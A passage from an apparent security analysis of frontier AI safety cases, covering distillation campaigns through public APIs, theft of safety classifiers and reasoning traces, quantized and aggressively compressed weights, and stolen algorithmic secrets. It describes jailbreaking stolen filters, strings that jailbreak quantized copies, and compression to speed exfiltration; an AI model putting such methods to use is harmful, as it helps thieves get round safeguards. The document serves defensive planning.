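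Even a small reward model could supply what a stolen base model lacks. A base model that rarely succeeds may still produce a good answer among many attempts, but a novice in biology cannot tell which one. A reward model that recognises good protocols could pick it out. The two models might then form a minimal sufficient set, although neither would be sufficient alone. Rivals evidently value this kind of judgement. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written criteria.

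A stolen safety classifier has no dangerous abilities, but a thief can practise jailbreaks on it unobserved, which could save him a lot of time. The novice in the example by Clymer and colleagues needs 330 days, most of them spent looking for jailbreaks. If practising on a stolen filter cut each search from a day to a tenth of a day, an invented figure, he would need 60 days. He would still face the model's own refusals and the monitoring of his account. If the developer retrained its filters every day, his copy would also become a less accurate guide to the current filter with each update. The developer cannot make stolen weights of the model itself less useful in this way.

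A developer can accept somewhat weaker protection for a filter than for the weights if it can detect the theft and replace the filter quickly. But a filter that is a fine-tuned copy of a dangerous model needs the same protection as that model.

### Distillation through the public interface

A rival can also distil a model without stealing any files, by collecting the answers the service gives to ordinary customers. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

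The numbers in Anthropic's September report are larger. Anthropic now attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, the biggest of them to Alibaba.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
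| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and trained on the replies.

Many of the campaigns sought reasoning traces, which are more useful for training a student model than answers alone because they show how to reach an answer. Anthropic now shows summaries in place of the raw reasoning and encrypts the original, but it acknowledges that some attempts to extract the raw traces succeeded. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Xint found a flaw that let researchers move reasoning traces between OpenAI models. In a February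 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese companies had gone beyond collecting such traces to more elaborate training methods.

The extent to which Chinese AI companies depend on distillation is disputed. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of the companies' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Experts disagree about how much companies such as Moonshot rely on distillation, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*.

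The public evidence that rivals attempted distillation is stronger than the evidence that they benefited from it. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but these dates are inconsistent, because R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic has logs that outsiders lack, but it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for the export controls that its findings support. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, while the company said it could not quantify them precisely.

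Both sides could be partly right. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 20 trillion in the hypothetical pretraining run. A distiller therefore still has to build its own base model, with its own chips and engineers. But small amounts of well-chosen text can have a large effect late in training, as midtraining did for Olmo 3. Klein describes distillation as a way to extract the results of a rival's reinforcement learning. A laboratory could do its own pretraining and still get much of its models' skill at reasoning and coding from another model's answers.

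Filters reduce what a distiller can get. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic has seen no attempts on Mythos 5, which is closed to the public, but Fable 5 runs on the same weights, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. If general reasoning carries over to dangerous subjects, blocking dangerous answers prevents only part of the transfer.

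Protecting stored files does not prevent distillation through the developer's service. The capability test counts that service as a public resource, so successful distillation lowers κ(∅), the cost of reaching the threshold without theft. If a rival can reach the threshold within its budget by training on the service's answers, none of the developer's files passes the test for that rival, and securing them would not keep the capability from it. The safety case then needs a separate claim about distillation. To support that claim, the developer could train a student model on answers from its own service, with all safeguards on and as many exchanges as a rival might collect before being caught, and then measure the student's dangerous abilities.

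The allowance for undetected exchanges should be large. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware notes that such purchases are hard to stop because the conversations can come from legitimate accounts.

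## Quantized and compressed copies

Quantization shrinks a model's file by storing each weight less precisely, whereas distillation trains a new, smaller model. Developers make quantized copies because they run faster and on fewer chips. A thief gains the same advantages and can also copy the smaller file in less time.

### Rounding and file size

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give a common rounding rule. To store a group of weights in *b* bits each, an engineer divides the range from the smallest weight to the largest into equal steps of size

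s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

and moves each weight to the nearest step. The file then needs only the number of the step for each weight, plus a few values for the group as a whole. For a group of four weights between −0.30 and 0.45, 4 bits give steps of 0.05 and 2 bits give steps of 0.25.

| Original weight | Step number, 4 bits | Restored value | Step number, 2 bits | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
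| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.11 | 4 | −0.10 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 |

Quantizing the example weights to 4 bits changes each one by at most 0.01. At 2 bits, the two middle weights become identical, and their original difference can't be recovered from the file.

The size of the file in bytes is

size = number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

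| Bits per weight | Size of a model with one trillion weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB |
| 8 | 1 TB |
| 4 | 500 GB |
| 1.15 | About 144 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, partly because they also store the step sizes. *QATFactory* (2026) reports that two common 4-bit formats take 4.25 and 4.50 bits per weight with these included. Engineers also leave sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, takes up 594 GB according to the programmer Simon Willison, compared with 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2. Volunteers shrink such files further. In *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, ubergarm offers a 493 GB copy at 3.85 bits per weight.

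The trillion-weight model needs 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each at 16 bits per weight, or seven at 4 bits, before any allowance for working memory. Quantization can therefore let people run a stolen model even if they could not afford to run the original.

### How much ability an 8-bit or 4-bit copy keeps

Liu and colleagues tested quantized reasoning models of several sizes. The table shows how a model with 32 billion weights scored when quantized with a leading method at each precision. The 8-bit version also rounds the numbers that the model computes as it runs.

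| Test | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.7 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 65.2 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 54.9 | 55.2 | 52.6 |
| Average | 74.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

With 3-bit weights, the average fell to 71.3 at best. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost more than 10 points at 3 bits. On AIME, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning lost 15 points at 3 bits, compared with 10 for a model of the same size that had learned by distillation. Developers of leading models use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so 3-bit copies of those models may be worse than the averages suggest.

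Quantization lowers performance more on long documents. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks with very long inputs or long answers. Two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average, while three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The effect varied widely between models. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on finding facts in long multilingual texts, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6.

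Results for agents are mixed. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion weights completed 80.0% of its tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites research by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit copies lost 1% to 3% on workflows and tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

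A benchmark score can also fail to show damage from quantization. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), 4-bit and 16-bit agents received statistically equivalent scores on a customer-service test, although the 4-bit agent made more failed tool calls. The extra failures didn't change the result because the test allows ten per episode. Someone using a stolen model to break into a computer network might not be able to fail that often, since each failure could set off an alarm.

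How much performance a quantized copy keeps also depends on the quantization method. *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) compared six 4-bit methods on programming tasks, using two 7-billion-weight models. One method consistently matched or beat the original, and another lost noticeably more on complex tasks. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), copies of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights kept between 93.5% and 98.1% of the original's average score, depending on the format and method.

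Studies disagree on whether quantization harms large models less than small ones. *Towards Green AI* (2026) finds that larger models tend to tolerate 4-bit storage better. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that 4-bit storage raised the prediction error of small models by one to two nats and changed the error of large models by a few tenths of a nat. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct next word typically falls by a factor of about 2.7. By contrast, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) quantized only the parts that retrieve information from earlier in a text, and found that larger models compensated less for the damage. In the OPT family, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in a model with 125 million weights to 98% in one with 6.7 billion. For an inventory, tests of whole quantized models are the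 better guide, because a thief would run the whole model. Those tests suggest that a 4-bit copy of a frontier model usually keeps nearly all its ability.

Quantization can weaken refusals while leaving other abilities intact. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that a quantized Qwen3-4B complied with more unsafe requests than the original, while its truthfulness changed less. They also built text strings that jailbroke quantized copies but had no effect on the full model. A developer that serves a quantized model has to run its safeguard tests on that version, since results from the 16-bit model may not carry over.

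### Models whose original is already quantized

The studies above mostly treat the 16-bit model as the original and the smaller file as an imperfect copy. Some recent models have no version better than the quantized one. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates rounded weights during training, so the model learns to work well with them.

Moonshot AI trained the expert layers of Kimi K2 Thinking, which hold most of the model's weights, for 4-bit storage during post-training and ran all its published tests at that precision, according to the model's documentation, *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Anyone can convert the file to 16 bits, but this makes it larger without restoring any lost detail. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, the documentation for a copy of the newer Kimi K3, also lists 4-bit weights and quantization-aware training. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b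 also stores its expert layers in 4 bits, and attributes the accuracy of such models to controlled training and careful choice of which layers to shrink.

DeepSeek took a similar approach with its V4 models. It stores most of the base version of V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, at 8 bits per weight and the expert layers of the finished version at 4 bits, so the less capable base model is the larger file. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights during training. At 32 bits, all 1.6 trillion weights would take up 6.4 TB, but a thief who only wanted to run the model would gain little from the master copy, because DeepSeek trained the model to work in the smaller format.

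A model trained with 4-bit arithmetic may still be stored at higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes pretraining a model on about 4.5 trillion tokens with 4-bit multiplications, while keeping the weights at 16 bits and a master copy at 32 bits. An inventory should therefore record the precision of each stored file and how the developer trained the model. If the developer trained the model for 4-bit use, the 4-bit file is the finished product, and calling it a compressed derivative could lead a security team to protect it too weakly.

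### Compression that need not run efficiently

Ordinary quantization has to produce a file that a chip can use quickly, which limits how small the file can be. A thief can accept a file that needs a long and costly repair before it works. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) measures how much smaller a model can become when such repair is allowed.

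Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entry in a shared list of typical patterns, then does the same with the remaining errors. After rebuilding a full set of weights from the compressed file, they trained the model further to repair the damage from compression. This used one billion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B (about 1.5 billion weights), roughly 0.01% of its pretraining text, and only 50 million for Qwen2-7B. They then tested both models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, on which guessing scores about 25%.

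| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Prediction error, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same repair training, no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

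The result for the larger model is much weaker. At 1.52 bits, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, which erased about half of its advantage over guessing and left it below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-weight model. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the loss, but the experiment does not separate the effect of shorter repair from that of model size.

MMLU scores also understate the damage. The smaller model's prediction error rose by 0.41 nats at 1.15 bits, so the probability it assigned to the correct next word typically fell by about a third. Brown and colleagues did not test programming, long reasoning or any dangerous skill, and both models are small and date from 2024.

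The paper suggests that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. This estimate rests on the mean squared difference between the original and compressed weights. The paper reports no full evaluations of the Llama 3 models, citing limited resources. A small difference in the weights is poor evidence of retained ability, partly because what counts as small depends on the size of the original weights. If the weights are typically around 0.01, setting them all to zero gives a mean squared error of only about 0.0001 but destroys the model. A safety case should treat compression to 0.1 bits per weight as an untested possibility.

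Even so, the repair is cheap enough that a safety case should consider it. By the approximation used for checkpoints, training the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights on one billion tokens would take about 2,100 chip-hours and cost $4,200. If it needed a hundred times as much text, the cost would be about $420,000, still far below the $99 million for training that model from scratch. Extreme compression makes the weights easier to steal but no easier to run, because the thief would still need enough chips to train the rebuilt model.

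### Why a smaller copy needs at least as much protection

Brown and colleagues use a simple formula to show how size affects the chance of a successful theft. If a developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, and copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ.

*T* is proportional to the size of the file. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day. If a 16-bit copy takes 200 days to steal, the thief succeeds 13% of the time. A 4-bit copy would take 50 days, raising the thief's chance of success to 61%, and a 1.15-bit copy would take about 14 days, raising it to 87%. The formula is crude because it ignores that a more active thief is easier to spot, but it shows why the developer cannot count the full model's size as a protection.

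A thief who reaches the 16-bit weights could compress them on the developer's own machines, but Brown and colleagues note that the computation might expose the theft. Taking a quantized copy that the developer has already made avoids that risk. Quantized copies are also the most likely to leave the main data centre. A quantized Mistral model has leaked, and other quantized copies run on phones or customers' servers.

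Making weights harder to compress has not helped much so far. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for this purpose, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the developer made a copy. The watermark survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against deliberate removal, and it helps only after a theft.

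A quantized copy of a dangerous model therefore belongs in the protected set by default, with at least the security of the original.

### Evidence that could justify less

A developer could protect a copy less strongly if the copy stayed below the capability threshold even after the best repair a thief could carry out. An average benchmark score cannot establish this. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that compression affects abilities unevenly. General knowledge held up relatively well, while fine-grained and context-dependent abilities could weaken even when the average stayed acceptable. A copy might also score poorly on average but keep the skill that the threshold covers, so the developer has to measure that skill directly.

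The testers also need to give the damaged model the help a thief would give it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the correct answer during its reasoning and then abandoned it. In such cases the model still has the ability, and someone who can check answers or who stops the model earlier may recover it. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found that giving a 7-billion-weight model stored at 8 bits one chance to correct a malformed step raised its success rate at using tools from 45% to 57%.

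After applying these aids, evaluators run repair training with the thief's budget and the best data he could obtain. On the invented scale used earlier, the threshold is 70, so with the same five-point safety margin as for checkpoints, a copy can leave the protected set only if it scores 65 or less after repair. The original might score 79 and a 4-bit copy 76, so the 4-bit copy clearly stays in the set. A 2-bit copy might score 41 as stored and 67 after repair, so it also stays in, although a test of the stored file alone would have excluded it.

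Few copies are likely to pass such a test and still be worth keeping. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, the 7-billion-weight model's tool use was flat from 8 bits down to 3 and collapsed at 2, which suggests that compression severe enough to make a copy harmless will often also make it unsellable. Deleting such a copy takes less work than proving it harmless.

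## Algorithmic secrets, training data and other means of rebuilding the model

A thief who learns how a developer built a model can build an equivalent one without taking the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, extends RAND's 2024 framework for protecting model weights to the unpublished methods behind a model.

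### What counts as an algorithmic secret

They define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. They sort these by the stage at which a developer uses them:

- Training insights include new architectures, training algorithms, methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computing power.
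- Post-training insights improve a finished base model, often at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, is an example that has since become public.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model cheaper to run or get better work out of it. They range from quantization to prompting methods and scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

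The definition leaves out weights, chips, raw datasets and public knowledge, although a company's private implementation of a public idea does count.

How easily a secret leaks depends on how long and complicated it is, how many employees need it, which files and people hold it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Its value to a thief depends on how well it works on other models and hardware, and on how soon someone else will discover or surpass it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. An engineer would struggle to smuggle out a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, but the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, likewise calls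 secrets much harder to secure than weights, because some are only a couple of lines of code. A secret that short can leak before the developer has any chance to notice, unlike a large weights file.

### RAND's workshop and its five levels of protection

Twenty experts rated possible attacks and defences for the study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. From their ratings, further interviews and published sources, the authors compiled 44 methods of attack, 38 of which come from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones are external surveillance, internal surveillance, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting employees to reveal secrets in conversation, exploiting former employees, and poisoning training data so that a deployed model later reveals secrets.

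The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at conferences. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, because exploiting an exposed password or a badly configured system takes little skill. The report describes five levels of protection, each against a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
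| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection on important machines |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, and no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the support of a state | Shielded rooms, travel rules, and false information planted to trace leaks |
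| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and the support of a leading state | Isolated networks, no remote work, and living quarters on site |

Each level of security for secrets builds on suitable security for the weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets, if it considers the weights a likelier target.

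The central measure is compartmentalisation, dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the highest security level, expects the most extreme forms to cause AI companies a prohibitive loss of productivity. Among RAND's experts, those from intelligence work mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

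The panel knew more about theft than about AI research, since only one participant had expertise in the latter, and its ratings are opinions rather than measurements. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how secrets get out than for judging which ones matter, which it leaves each organisation to decide.

### How much computing a stolen method saves

A thief can run stolen weights immediately. A thief who steals a training method must first find the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but can then use the method on every model they build, including ones more capable than the model they might have stolen. A thief without those resources can sell the method to someone who has them.

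Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the gain from better methods at about threefold a year, meaning that developers can reach the same performance with a third of the computing they needed a year before. If a developer's private methods are *k* years ahead of public ones, and the yearly gain is *r*, a thief who learns all of them divides his computing costs by

rᵏ.

At a threefold efficiency gain per year, two years of secrets reduce the cost of pretraining by a factor of 3² = 9. Pretraining the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights cost $83 million. If that price reflects the developer's private methods, a group limited to public ones would need $747 million. A group with a pretraining budget between those two figures could pretrain the model only if it had the secrets.

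The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Across that interval alone, two years' worth of secrets could reduce the computing needed by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to 40.

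Other estimates differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates about sixfold a year by comparing models' abilities with the computing used to train them. It estimates about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, for models that used the most efficient methods of their time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, gives a low estimate of 2.1-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold.

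| Yearly gain | Estimate from | Value of two years' secrets | Pretraining cost with public methods | Time saved for a group with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.4 | $366 million | 21 months |
| 3 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 9 | $747 million | 22 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 36 | $3.0 billion | 23 months |
| 9 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 81 | $6.7 billion | 23 months |

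The last column assumes that public methods keep improving at the same rate, so the group could eventually afford the model without stealing anything. The cost estimates differ by a factor of 18, but the time saved hardly changes because it can't exceed the two-year lead. A developer that knows its lead can therefore estimate the delay from secrecy without settling the dispute over the rate. But it may not know its lead very precisely, since competitors also keep their methods secret.

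### When one stolen trick is worth little

To find the source of the gains, Gundlach and colleagues also trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computing each innovation saved. Most improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a combined factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

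By their extrapolation, 88% of the progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. For very small training runs, ten years of progress might amount to a factor of only about 20, less than the improvement in chips over a decade. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, so their figures for large runs are uncertain, and they did not test datasets or reinforcement learning.

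Both of the big changes are public, so a thief already has them. If a developer's lead consists of many small improvements, someone who learns one of them gains little, and keeping them in separate compartments protects most of their value. If the lead comes from a single discovery comparable to the transformer, a leak from one compartment could give most of it away. Well-funded thieves would gain most from such a discovery, because the saving grows with the size of the training run. The discovery might look unimpressive in small experiments, so the fact that it works at scale would itself be a secret.

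### Methods that could make a public model dangerous

Few groups can afford a large pretraining run, but post-training or elicitation methods, which get better work out of an existing model, cost much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use such methods to improve the performance of publicly available base models.

Algorithmic insights can have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. Insights can also be simple. RAND's examples include the finding that adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to a question can change how some models answer it.

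Once downloadable models come close to the threshold, a single such method can pass the capability test, like the eight-point training method in the earlier example. Applying a method to a model the size of Olmo 3 would cost about $226,000 if it needed as much computing as Ai2's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning, while a new prompt would cost almost nothing.

A developer's safety tests are a likely source of such methods. To learn whether a model has reached the threshold, testers search for the prompts, tools and training examples that best bring out its dangerous skills. Their notes are, in effect, tested instructions for doing the same to another model, though some will not carry over, since a prompt that suits one model may fail on another. The developer can measure how well its best methods carry over by applying them to the strongest downloadable model. This should be fairly inexpensive,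 because the developer already employs the people who know the methods.

### Training data, practice environments and agent software

Some of what researchers credit to better algorithms may come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises this possibility and says that relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates of the yearly gain by close to a factor of ten. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts two open models, Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, and the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

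Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares improvements in model design, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. At face value, the result suggests that better data engineering accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, though Patel and Han call that reading naive. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the creators of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain.

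A stolen dataset could save a thief as much work as a stolen method. RAND's definition of insights excludes raw datasets, and its earlier framework concerns weights, so a developer that relied only on these two could overlook its data.

A pretraining dataset is harder to steal than the weights because it is much larger. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, 80 times as much as the 16-bit weights of the hypothetical model. A thief might do better to steal the filter used to select the text and run it on a public copy of the web. Post-training data is easier to steal because it is smaller. A million worked examples of 5,000 tokens each would fit into 20 gigabytes.

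Reinforcement learning environments are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. For cybersecurity, an environment might be a program with a known flaw and a script that checks whether the model has broken in. A thief with many of these could train a downloadable model to attack software without an expert to grade its attempts. Fewer biology tasks can be scored this way, because laboratory checks are slow.

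Agent software, which includes scaffolds, can improve a model's work without further training. Developers install some of it on customers' computers, where people can study it, so the capability test should count that version as public. A developer should separately test any internal versions it has for finding software flaws or automating its own research.

The developer should apply the capability test to each of these items, alone and in combination with other artifacts, such as a base model without post-training.

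### Trade secrets in court

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In 2023, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding still worked at Google in December 2023, 19 months after his first upload. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

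In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for stealing the trade secrets.

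The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

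Ding's files could help someone build the machines used to train a model. Prosecutors said the technology could have given him and his companies an unfair advantage, but they would still have been far from having a dangerous model.

The case of Peter Williams is closer to what a theft of attack code or cybersecurity environments might look like, although it did not involve AI. Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, sold components of cyber exploits to a Russian broker. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In February 2026, the US government also sanctioned the broker, which was the first use of a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.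 Prison and sanctions may deter other thieves, but the buyer still keeps what he has learned, so a safety case should not count them as a way to recover from a theft.

### Whether secrets belong in the safety case

The best reason for a safety case to cover secrets is that a thief can use them to recreate the capability the case is meant to contain. A model built from stolen methods has none of the developer's filters, and it could harm people just as a stolen copy of the weights could. If the safety case ignored secrets, its argument could still be formally valid after a hostile state had stolen the developer's complete method for building the model.

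The best reason to cover these secrets in a separate, time-limited claim is that stealing one leaves current safeguards intact and creates no unguarded copy of the model. The thief must still use the secret to build a model and may fail, and meanwhile the secret loses value as others catch up. Keeping the model off the market would not protect the secrets, because the company's researchers would still know them.

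Leaks of algorithmic secrets are also harder to rule out. A developer can count the copies of a weights file and log access to each one, but it cannot show that none of several hundred researchers has disclosed a secret in conversation. If a safety case required such proof, either it would never pass or reviewers would learn to accept weak evidence.

The separate claim could state that even with all the developer's current methods, no group within a given budget could reach the threshold before a given date. In the earlier example, pretraining takes 174 days on 10,000 chips, so the developer might make the claim for five months at a time. A state with 50,000 chips could finish in five weeks, so the developer would have to show that its secrets are secure against that state.

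A company may not know when a theft began, as Ding's 19 months suggest, so each renewal of the claim has to allow for secrets that someone has already stolen and started to use.

A time-limited claim suits methods that save computing in large training runs, because a thief needs months to benefit from them. The main safety case should instead cover, alongside the weights, any method, dataset or environment that could make a downloadable model dangerous within days. Many of these are prompts, code or data that the developer can list and secure, so they are easier to account for than everything its researchers know.

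## Where copies are held, and how far the least protected one sets the exposure

After a developer works out its protected set, it must find every copy of those artifacts. The same weights can be in the memory of thousands of serving chips, in a cloud company's data centre, on a research cluster and in a backup store, and a thief needs only one copy. Some holders (the organisations, teams and systems that store or run the copies) could do their work without a complete copy.

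### What each holder needs

| Holder | What its work requires | Does it need a complete copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving fleet | Weights in chip memory around the clock | Yes, but no person has to read the file |
| Cloud partner | The same, plus staff who can repair the machines | Yes, on hardware the developer doesn't own |
| Research cluster | Weights that researchers can train, compare and examine | Yes, usually in many versions |
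| Backup store | A file that someone can restore after a failure | Yes, but encrypted and not running |
| Outside evaluator | Answers from the model, sometimes with filters off | Rarely |
| Government or customer premises | A model that runs on a closed network | Yes |
| User device | A model that works without a connection | Yes, though of a small model |

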